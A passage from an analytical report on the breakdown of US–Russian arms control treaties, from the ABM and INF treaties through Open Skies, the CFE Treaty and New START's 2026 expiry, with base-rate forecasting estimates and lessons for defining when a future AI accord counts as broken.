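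Russia dropped only one agreement, START II, which had not yet taken effect. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, the core of the Russian force. Russia's parliament approved it only in April 2000, with conditions. A clause quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) made an American exit from the ABM Treaty grounds for leaving START II. Russia also refused to let START II take effect until the United States ratified the 1997 demarcation agreements, which the United States never did.

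On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, the Russian foreign ministry announced that the conditions for START II to enter into force no longer existed. Because the treaty had never been in force, Russia gave up only a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered the step more symbolic than substantive, because the treaty was unlikely to take effect anyway. Russia was nevertheless free to keep its multiple-warhead missiles and build new ones, and it did both.

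The Arms Control Association suggested at the time that Moscow stayed calm partly because it doubted that the United States would deploy a national missile defence soon. The United States placed its first interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons designed to evade defences and said the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had prompted them. A forecaster who judged the consequences of the withdrawal by Russia's reaction in 2002 would have underestimated them.

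### What a forecaster could have seen before the ABM notice

In December 1996, five years before the United States gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, the treaties on the list had accumulated about 56 treaty-years without a breakdown. If the true breakdown rate were 5% a year, a record that clean would occur only about 6% of the time, and a given treaty would have a 22% chance of breaking down within five years. The record alone could therefore hardly support a forecast above one in five, and most people would have given a much lower figure. There were signs in the news of trouble, but not of withdrawal. Republicans controlled Congress and wanted a national missile defence, but Clinton had just won a second term and was negotiating to preserve the treaty.

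The outlook was quite different by the evening of 13 December 2000, exactly a year before the notice, when Al Gore conceded the presidential election to Bush. In September 1999 Bush had promised to offer Russia amendments and, if it refused them, to give prompt notice of withdrawal. Russia had been refusing Clinton's much smaller changes, and the 1999 act was law. A forecaster who took the campaign promise seriously should have put the chance of notice within four years well above one half. The main evidence for a lower estimate was that the interceptors did not yet work.

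Meanwhile, the base rate had improved to no breakdowns in about 80 treaty-years, so anyone who relied on it grew more confident that the treaty would last while the specific evidence turned against its survival.

### The missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe unless negotiations removed the threat, and the first arrived in late 1983. A Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes of launch, leaving Soviet leaders almost no time to judge whether a warning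 was real. Each side was therefore willing to give up its own missiles to get rid of the other's.

A dispute over missile defence nearly prevented the INF Treaty. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would not settle anything unless Reagan confined his missile defence programme to the laboratory. He dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles in February 1987, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December.

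By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed all the missiles the treaty covered, and the Soviet Union had given up more than twice as many as the United States. Inspectors watched the destruction, checked bases at short notice and kept a permanent presence outside one missile plant in each country. These inspection rights expired at the end of May 2001, after thirteen years. The ban itself had no end date, but from then on each government had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

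An early dispute over the INF treaty began in 1990, when it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said the transfers predated the treaty. The United States complained of bad faith, and the missiles' new owners eventually destroyed them.

The larger strain came from countries outside the treaty. China, Iran, North Korea and others built missiles of the banned ranges while Russia and the United States could not. Putin complained in 2007 that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests. In October of that year, Moscow and Washington jointly invited other states to join the ban, without result. American commanders later made a similar complaint. The head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's land-based force would violate the treaty if China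 belonged to it.

### The 9M729 and the Russian counter-charges

In July 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Years later American officials identified it as the 9M729 and explained how they thought Russia had hidden its range. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to the officials, Russia flew the 9M729 well past 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly the longer distance.

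Russia at first said it did not know which missile Washington meant. After Washington named it in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but put its maximum range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed reporters and foreign military attachés a launcher and missile container near Moscow, but a static display could not establish the missile's range. The American case rested on secret intelligence, so outsiders could not check it either. The evidence for a breach is still strong, because the Dutch government said its own services had confirmed the violation, and in December 2018 all the NATO allies endorsed the finding, including several that badly wanted to keep the treaty.

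Russia made three charges in return. It objected to the target missiles used in US missile-defence tests, which resembled banned missiles, and to armed drones, which it regarded as cruise missiles. The most serious charge concerned the missile-defence site in Romania, where the United States had installed a land version of the Mk 41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Washington replied that the site held only interceptors and lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks, but Russia had no inspection rights to check this.

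### The exit of 2019

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF treaty, and complained about China as well as Russia. On 4 December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. The deadline passed, and on 2 February 2019 the United States both suspended its obligations in response to the breach and gave six months' notice under the exit clause, citing the 9M729 missile as the extraordinary event. Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States launched a cruise missile from a land-based Mk 41 launcher and flew it more than 500 kilometres.

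China influenced Washington's decision, but the United States formally cited only Russia's breach of the INF Treaty. China had not violated the treaty because it had never been a party. It also refused to join later talks and, according to the Congressional Research Service, pointed out that it deployed far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia.

### Russia's moratorium and its end

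Putin responded to the American exit by promising not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. Liang (2025) describes what followed in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. NATO rejected the promise almost at once because, by American count, Russia had already deployed four battalions of the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin offered to let inspectors verify that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, in exchange for inspections of the sites in Romania and Poland. The United States said in early 2022 that it was willing to discuss transparency measures, then broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

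American missiles began to appear abroad soon afterwards. In 2024 the US Army took its Typhon system, which fires Tomahawks from a trailer-mounted derivative of the Mk 41 launcher, to the Philippines for exercises. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) recounts that in July 2024 Washington and Berlin announced that American units with Typhon and a new hypersonic missile would deploy to Germany from 2026, and that Putin threatened to drop the moratorium in response. Typhon and the hypersonic missile went to Australia in July 2025.

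Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. According to the Russian news agency TASS, the foreign ministry said that the conditions for observing it had disappeared because the United States was moving towards deployment in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. This was a weak justification under the terms of the 2019 promise, which applied region by region, because the American systems were in Asia and the German plan had not yet been carried out.

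Even before August 2025 the moratorium had restrained Russia less than it seemed to. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia's defenders could say that it had promised not to deploy such missiles but had made no promise about using one. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, estimates that with several warheads the missile flies about 3,500 kilometres, well within the range the INF treaty banned.

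Belarus has since become the main place to watch. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, announced on 18 December 2025 that the Oreshnik had arrived, and Lewis and his colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* reports that the head of Ukraine's military intelligence said in September 2026 that a Russian brigade with Oreshniks was stationed in the country. It counts three known Oreshnik strikes on Ukraine, the latest in May 2026, each of which did minimal damage. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje*, a Czech report from October, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how many launchers are in Belarus or whether complete missiles are with them. It also says that the purpose is mainly political, because moving a missile of this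 range five kilometres past the Russian border gives no useful extra reach.

The American deployment that Russia had cited most often did not happen. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon cancelled the missile battalion for Germany after a dispute between Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the war in Iran, according to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). Germany had also asked to buy its own Typhon launchers, but that request had made no progress by then (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). In July, Germany announced that it would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil (Defense News, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, 2026). Delivery may be slow. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Striking reversal* notes that American forces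 fired a thousand or more Tomahawks at Iran and will want to refill their own stocks first.

Seven years after the INF Treaty ended, neither side has rebuilt anything like its 1980s arsenal in Europe. Russia has gone further than the United States there, with the 9M729 battalions and the Oreshnik, while the American deployments have mostly been in Asia.

### What a forecaster could have seen before the INF notice

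In February 2014, five years before the notice, the list showed two breakdowns, the ABM Treaty and the CFE Treaty, in about 160 treaty-years. That is 1.25% a year, or a 6% chance that the INF Treaty would break down within five years. Counting only the years since 2000 gives two breakdowns in about 85 treaty-years and an 11% chance. Both figures were low given what was already known. *The New York Times* had reported days earlier that Washington suspected Russia of a banned test, and Putin had been complaining about the treaty since 2007. But most of this suggested that Russia would be the one to leave, whereas Russia preferred to stay in and, according to the United States, cheat.

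By February 2018 the finding had gone unresolved for more than three years. American officials had said that Russia was now fielding the missile, and in December 2017 the Trump administration had announced research on an American ground-launched missile of the banned range. The treaty allowed research, and the administration described the work as a way to press Russia back into compliance. A forecaster could reasonably have believed that explanation and perhaps put the chance that the United States would give notice of withdrawal within a year at one in five. Withdrawal became more likely that April, when John Bolton, who had argued in print in 2011 that the United States should leave the treaty unless other countries joined it, became national security adviser.

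### A wanted technology and an alleged breach

The United States gave quite different grounds for the two withdrawals, but an alleged breach does not by itself explain when it left. Reagan stayed in the ABM Treaty despite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Bush left it without alleging a breach. The Obama administration found Russia in breach of the INF Treaty in 2014 but kept the treaty for the rest of its term. Trump left over the same missile, the 9M729, although by then Russia had moved from testing it to deploying it. The American government's own wish for the banned weapons fits the timing better. Bush wanted missile defences, and by 2018 the Pentagon wanted missiles to match China's. The first overseas deployment of Typhon was to the Philippines, which the 9M729 does not threaten.

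It's hard to know whether the INF Treaty would have survived if Russia had complied. China's missiles would still have given the administration a reason to withdraw, but without a Russian breach it would have had to justify withdrawal by citing a country outside the treaty, as Bush had done with the ABM Treaty, and to act against the wishes of its European allies.

Spending on the banned weapon is a useful warning sign in both cases. Washington funded such work for several years before giving notice on the ABM Treaty, and for about a year before giving notice on the INF Treaty. But spending can also be a false alarm. The Reagan administration spent billions of dollars on space-based defences in the 1980s, and the ABM Treaty outlasted that programme by almost a decade.

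The two breakdowns are also partly linked. In 2000 Putin named the INF Treaty among the agreements that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would endanger. The Romanian site at the centre of Russia's counter-charges was a missile-defence base that would have been much harder to build under the ABM Treaty, which banned deploying strategic defences abroad. By the American account, though, Russia was working on the 9M729 for reasons of its own.

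## Open Skies and the CFE Treaty: when some parties leave and the treaty stays

The ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States withdrew from them. Open Skies had 34 members and the CFE Treaty had 30, so neither ended when one great power withdrew. Both still formally exist in 2026, although neither the United States nor Russia implements them. It is therefore unclear when, or even whether, they broke down.

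### How Open Skies worked

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the Soviet government refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, and 24 countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

A member that wanted to look at another's territory gave at least 72 hours' notice and then sent an unarmed aircraft with approved cameras, or joined a flight that another member had organised. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that the observers had to finish within 96 hours of arriving and that the host could propose changes to the flight plan only for safety reasons. Davis stresses in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that no member could declare any area or military base off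 limits.

Any member of the Open Skies Treaty could buy copies of the pictures from any flight. The cameras had a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but slightly less detailed than the best commercial satellite images. The United States, with its own spy satellites, never relied on the treaty for intelligence. Smaller European countries without satellites got more from it, because they could choose when and where to look.

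Each member had an active quota, the number of flights it could make in a year, and a passive quota, the number it had to accept. The United States had a quota of 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus, which shared one quota. No other member had more than 12. Members negotiated each year's flights in the autumn and confirmed them in the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna. The commission decides by consensus, so a single country could block the whole schedule.

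The Open Skies Treaty took almost ten years to enter into force because it needed 20 ratifications, including one from every country that had to accept eight or more flights a year. Ukraine, Russia and Belarus could therefore each hold it up, and Ukraine did not ratify until 2000, followed by Russia and Belarus in 2001. Members made trial flights in the meantime, but they had no right under the treaty to fly over Russia until it took effect on 1 January 2002. By 2020 they had flown more than 1,500 missions.

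### The Georgian border and Kaliningrad

The Open Skies Treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a country that is not a member. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From 2010 it refused flights along its border with them, arguing that neither had joined the treaty. Most other members regard both regions as part of Georgia, which had joined, so accepting Russia's restriction would have meant accepting their independence. Russia also argued, according to the Arms Control Association, that aircraft could photograph the border strip without flying over it.

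Georgia retaliated in 2012 by barring Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 it refused any schedule that included a Russian flight over Georgia, so the commission could not agree on a schedule and the members flew no regular missions that year. They reached a compromise in October 2018, according to the Berlin research group BITS (2018), and resumed flights in 2019.

The other long dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, claiming that a Polish mission had endangered civil aviation. In 2017 the United States retaliated by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stops for Russian crews at two air bases. Russia then closed some of its airfields to American observers. In September 2019 Russia refused a Canadian–American flight over a military exercise,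 citing flight safety. It offered another slot, which the United States rejected.

Russia did restrict flights, and most of the European members objected. But the restrictions covered small parts of a very large country, and Russia sometimes relaxed them. In February 2020 it let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, perhaps to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

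### The American and Russian exits

The Trump administration announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave Open Skies. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited the Kaliningrad limit, the Georgian border strip and the refused flight of 2019. He also alleged that Russia appeared to use its Open Skies pictures to plan attacks on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. He offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance within the six-month notice period. Russia did not, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

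The allegation about targeting is a weak reason for leaving, since Russia has its own satellites and can buy commercial images as sharp as those the treaty allowed. The complaints about compliance were better founded but mostly old. Davis notes that the State Department expressed serious concerns in its public reports from 2005 to 2017 but did not formally find a violation. It did find one in the 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration had drafted in full. As with the INF Treaty, the breach had lasted for years under a government that preferred to stay in the treaty.

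None of the other members thought the breaches serious enough to endanger the treaty. Ten NATO countries and two partners issued a joint statement regretting the American decision and promising to carry on. In December 2019, Congress had set conditions for a withdrawal, and it later complained that the administration had not given it the required warning. By giving notice in May, Trump ensured that the exit would take effect before a new president could be sworn in.

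Spending on the Open Skies Treaty would have misled a forecaster. BITS observed in November 2018 that Russia and the United States were both investing heavily in new aircraft and sensors for it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the US Air Force cancelled its replacement aircraft two months later.

After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their pictures to Washington. Russia could still observe American bases in Europe. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes what happened next. Russia asked the remaining members for written guarantees that they would not close off areas with American bases or give the United States data from flights over Russia. On 22 December 2020 it demanded a binding answer before 1 January.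 Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking, and on 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin withdrawing.

Russia also said it might reverse course if the United States came back. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the US withdrawal, but his State Department told allies in March 2021 that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a legally doubtful way around it. On 27 May the United States told Russia that it would not return. Russia gave notice on 18 June and left on 18 December 2021.

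### What the remaining members still do

Open Skies still has 32 members, including Belarus and Ukraine. The OSCE, the security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission, says on its page *Open Skies Consultative Commission* that the commission still meets every month and reviews the quotas every year.

The remaining flights are much less useful. Almost a third of all missions used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another. Western members have therefore turned to places such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the defence ministry announced three flights in 2026. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) reported that a German aircraft would carry observers from four other countries in May. RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) reported a Turkish flight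 with British and Slovak observers, and its *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) reported a Romanian flight.

Few aircraft are left to make these flights. Graef counted eight countries with certified aircraft at the end of 2021, one of which had already stopped flying. By July 2025 the members were using three aircraft, one each from Romania, Germany and Turkey, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025).

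### The CFE Treaty's ceilings and data exchange

The CFE Treaty dealt with the danger of a surprise attack by conventional forces in Europe, where the Warsaw Pact had many more tanks and guns than NATO. The 22 members of the two alliances signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural mountains and limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total, and extra limits on the northern and southern flanks stopped either side from massing forces there. By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

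Every December each member gave the others a list of its units in the area, their locations and the treaty-limited weapons each held. Other members could then send inspectors at short notice to check the list. If a country declared 31 tanks at a base and the inspectors counted 40, it had to explain the difference. The lists and inspections also helped governments notice unusual troop movements, which was useful even when every member was well below the ceilings.

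The division into two alliances soon made little sense. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and in 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO while the treaty still counted their tanks in the same group as Russia's. In November 1999 the members signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul that replaced the alliance ceilings with a separate ceiling for each country.

### The adapted treaty and Russia's suspension

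Russia promised at the same Istanbul summit to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to close or negotiate over its bases in Georgia. NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept these promises. Russia ratified the treaty in 2004 and argued that the promises were a separate matter. By 2007 it had left most of its Georgian bases but still had troops in Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova.

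The delay mattered more to Russia after Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004. None of them belonged to the CFE Treaty, and only the adapted version allowed new members, so no treaty limit covered NATO forces stationed there. The old flank limits still restricted where Russia could put its forces on its own territory. The United States was also arranging to use bases in Bulgaria and Romania and planning missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic.

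Putin threatened to stop implementing the CFE Treaty in April 2007, and a conference in Vienna that June failed to settle the dispute. On 14 July he signed a decree suspending Russia's participation, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia had waited 150 days, the notice period for a full withdrawal, although the treaty had no clause on suspension. In June 2023 NATO still said that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty "without a legal basis".

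Both sides had a case. Russia was bound by ceilings designed for an alliance that no longer existed, and NATO governments were blocking the adapted treaty that would have fixed this. But Russia had not fully kept the promises it made about Georgia and Moldova at the summit that produced that treaty. Russia said it would return if the other members brought the adapted treaty into force, so the suspension looks like a failed attempt to force ratification.

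Russia stopped sending data and accepting inspectors. It no longer considered itself bound by the ceilings, although it said it had no plans for a large build-up. NATO members kept supplying Russia with data for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped doing so and closed their bases to Russian inspectors, while still observing the treaty with the other members. In 2015 Russia also stopped attending the treaty's consultative group (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023).

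Russia finally left the CFE Treaty during its full-scale war in Ukraine. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 29 May 2023, and it took effect on 7 November. Moscow blamed the United States and the enlargement of NATO, according to Rappler. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary", saying it was unsustainable to comply while Russia did not. The American suspension took effect on 7 December. By suspending the treaty rather than leaving it, the NATO governments kept the option of reviving it without a new ratification.

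### When did these treaties break down?

Scholars do not always classify treaties as simply in force or ended. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a dataset of such agreements, codes the INF Treaty as "not valid" but gives the CFE Treaty a separate status, "suspended". The dataset also codes the 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia as in force, although Russian troops never returned to their pre-war positions as the plan required. Forecasters may therefore learn little about whether an agreement works from its legal status, even when that status is coded correctly.

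The end dates of Open Skies and the CFE Treaty depend on what counts as a breakdown. The next table applies four definitions to these two treaties and leaves the other eight on the list unchanged.

| What counts as a breakdown | Open Skies | CFE Treaty | Breakdowns since 2000, all ten agreements | Treaty-years since 2000, all ten agreements | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington or Moscow suspends or leaves | 22 Nov 2020 | 12 Dec 2007 | 5 | 130 | 3.8% |
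| Washington or Moscow legally leaves | 22 Nov 2020 | 7 Nov 2023 | 5 | 146 | 3.4% |
| Both have suspended or left | 18 Dec 2021 | 7 Dec 2023 | 5 | 147 | 3.4% |
| The whole treaty ends | None | None | 3 | 154 | 2.0% |

Counting a breakdown only when a government legally withdraws, or only when both governments have left, adds about 16 treaty-years but barely changes the breakdown rate. Counting one only when the whole treaty ends nearly halves the rate, because Open Skies and the CFE Treaty no longer count as breakdowns and keep adding treaty-years even though they no longer operate between Washington and Moscow. Assuming a constant rate, this raises the estimated chance that an agreement lasts ten years from 68% to 82%.

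An AI accord between two powers should count as broken from the day either one suspends or leaves it, because it has no other members to keep it going. The list of ten agreements dates breakdowns the same way.

Three treaties in this record were suspended (the CFE Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START), and none resumed. The best objection to counting a suspension as a breakdown is that it may be temporary, and Russia did offer to resume the CFE Treaty on conditions. Three cases can't show that a suspension is always final, but they give a forecaster little reason to expect a recovery.

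Each treaty should also count as only one breakdown, however many governments leave. Russia left Open Skies largely because the United States had, and by then treaty flights between the two countries had ended. Counting Russia's exit separately would raise the recent total to six and the rate to 4.6%. NATO members likewise suspended the CFE Treaty in 2023 in response to Russia's withdrawal.

An AI accord with many members is harder to code. If the United States and China both left and thirty other countries kept inspecting one another's data centres, the question "Is the accord in force?" would resolve as yes. Most people asking it would want to know whether the two leading powers were still bound, so the question should name them.

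## New START: suspended in 2023, expired in 2026

New START had only two parties, so it could not continue among remaining members as Open Skies did. Its end is still hard to date. In February 2023 Russia stopped doing most of what the treaty required, but it never gave notice of withdrawal and said it would keep to the weapons limits until the treaty expired. Forecasters can code the case in three ways, and their choice changes the base rate.

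### The limits and the checks

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 that December, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to get down to three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, counting every warhead mounted on a deployed long-range missile and one for each deployed heavy bomber
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
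- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, whether deployed or not

Both governments met the limits by the deadline in February 2018. The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly load, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains. By convention, the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry up to 20. American bombers have not routinely carried nuclear weapons since 1992, when the Air Force put the weapons in storage.

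Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The two governments therefore exchanged full lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers every six months, and notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it for them to count. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one, and twenty picks over two years would have an 88% chance. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

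### An end date that nobody could move

The first Trump administration left the question of extending New START beyond its first ten years until late 2020, when it offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia rejected those terms. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Putin on the full five years the treaty allowed. The extension took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. Biden did not need a new Senate vote, because the option was already in the text the Senate had approved.

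Because the extension used up the option, the limits would end on 5 February 2026 unless the two governments made a new agreement. New START had taken about eleven months to negotiate and another ten to enter into force, so a successor would probably need about two years. Talks on what should follow began in July 2021. The two sides met three times before Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. By early 2024, no talks were under way, and a forecaster could have put the chance of having a successor treaty in time at close to zero. A breakdown rate was of little use for this forecast, because New START would expire even if neither government did anything.

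### How the checks stopped

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them, Russia announced on 8 August 2022 that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. It said Western sanctions had blocked flights and made visas harder to get, so that in practice only the Americans could inspect. The State Department replied that sanctions did not stop Russian inspectors from travelling. The treaty's commission, which handled such disputes, was due to meet in Cairo at the end of November, but Russia called off the meeting shortly before it began.

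On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the treaty's commission. It judged that Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and did not accuse it of having too many weapons.

Russia had complained since 2018 that it could not confirm that some American reductions were permanent. The United States had met its limits partly by disabling 56 launch tubes on submarines and converting 41 bombers so that they could not carry nuclear weapons. The complaint had some substance, since the Federation of American Scientists lists reopening those tubes, four on each submarine, among the American options after the treaty, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for the work from March 2026. But the work would face strong internal opposition and could take years.

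Putin announced the suspension in a speech on 21 February 2023. He said the two countries had signed their earlier treaties "in a climate of trust" that no longer existed, according to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), a report by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE. He also accused NATO of helping Ukraine attack the bomber bases the Americans wanted to inspect. For Russia to return, the United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine, and arms control talks would have to include Britain and France. Russia stopped supplying data, notices of weapon movements and telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight).

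The American countermeasures mirrored the Russian steps. In March 2023 Washington withheld its half-yearly data. On 1 June it stopped sending notices about the location and status of its missiles and launchers, stopped sharing telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said all of these steps were reversible if Russia complied again.

### Did Russia keep to the limits?

The last figures from both sides date from 1 September 2022. Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers, and the United States declared 1,420 on 659. In May 2023 the United States published newer figures for its own forces and invited Russia to do the same, but Russia did not.

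After that, outsiders depended on American intelligence and Russian assurances. The State Department's yearly reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The report on 2024 said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this finding came from satellites and other remote collection, without on-site inspections. A small excess is plausible, since Russia had almost no room under the limit in 2022, but remote collection is poor at counting warheads inside missiles. The finding that Russia made no large increase is more reliable, because a large increase would have been harder to hide.

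### Putin's offer and the American answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification. Trump said two weeks later that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026.

The treaty expired the next day. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports the statements that followed. Axios reported on 5 February that American and Russian officials, meeting in Abu Dhabi, had discussed observing the limits informally for six months while negotiations began. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she knew of no such agreement. Trump posted that the United States would seek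 a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and he called New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated". His State Department had documented the breaches on inspections and data, but had found at most a small excess of warheads.

The United States justified letting the limits lapse mainly by pointing to China, which had accepted no limits and whose stockpile had grown from perhaps 200 warheads or fewer in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the next agreement had to address China's build-up and cover all Russian nuclear weapons. New START had left out short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. China's ambassador answered that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage and that the United States and Russia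 should cut their arsenals first. He also urged Washington to accept the Russian offer.

Trump was less insistent than his officials on including China. In an interview with *The New York Times* on 7 January, he said it would be appropriate for the Chinese to join, but he would make a deal with Russia without them. China's refusal therefore does not fully explain why the United States left Putin's offer unanswered. Washington would have given up little by accepting an unverified one-year cap, but doing so might have weakened its argument that limits on two countries were out of date.

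Some American specialists thought that refusing the offer was a mistake. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee on 3 February that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if Washington dropped the limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea, though the maximum at sea is higher. Both countries could also load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers, which would take the United States only days or weeks.

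### Limits without a treaty

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the central limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. The United States has made no matching promise. By late September neither country had shown any sign of deploying extra warheads or launchers, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). Adding warheads to a submarine in port is hard to see from outside, so this is only moderate evidence that neither has deployed more. Putin's original offer would have run until 5 February 2027, which makes that a natural date for Moscow to reconsider.

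No treaty capped long-range nuclear weapons for the seventeen years between the expiry of the SALT I freeze in 1977 and START I's entry into force. The Federation of American Scientists overlooks this gap when it describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without such a cap. In 1977, however, the two sides were still negotiating SALT II, whereas after New START expired they had no treaty, understanding or talks, as Kommersant observes.

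### Talks in 2026

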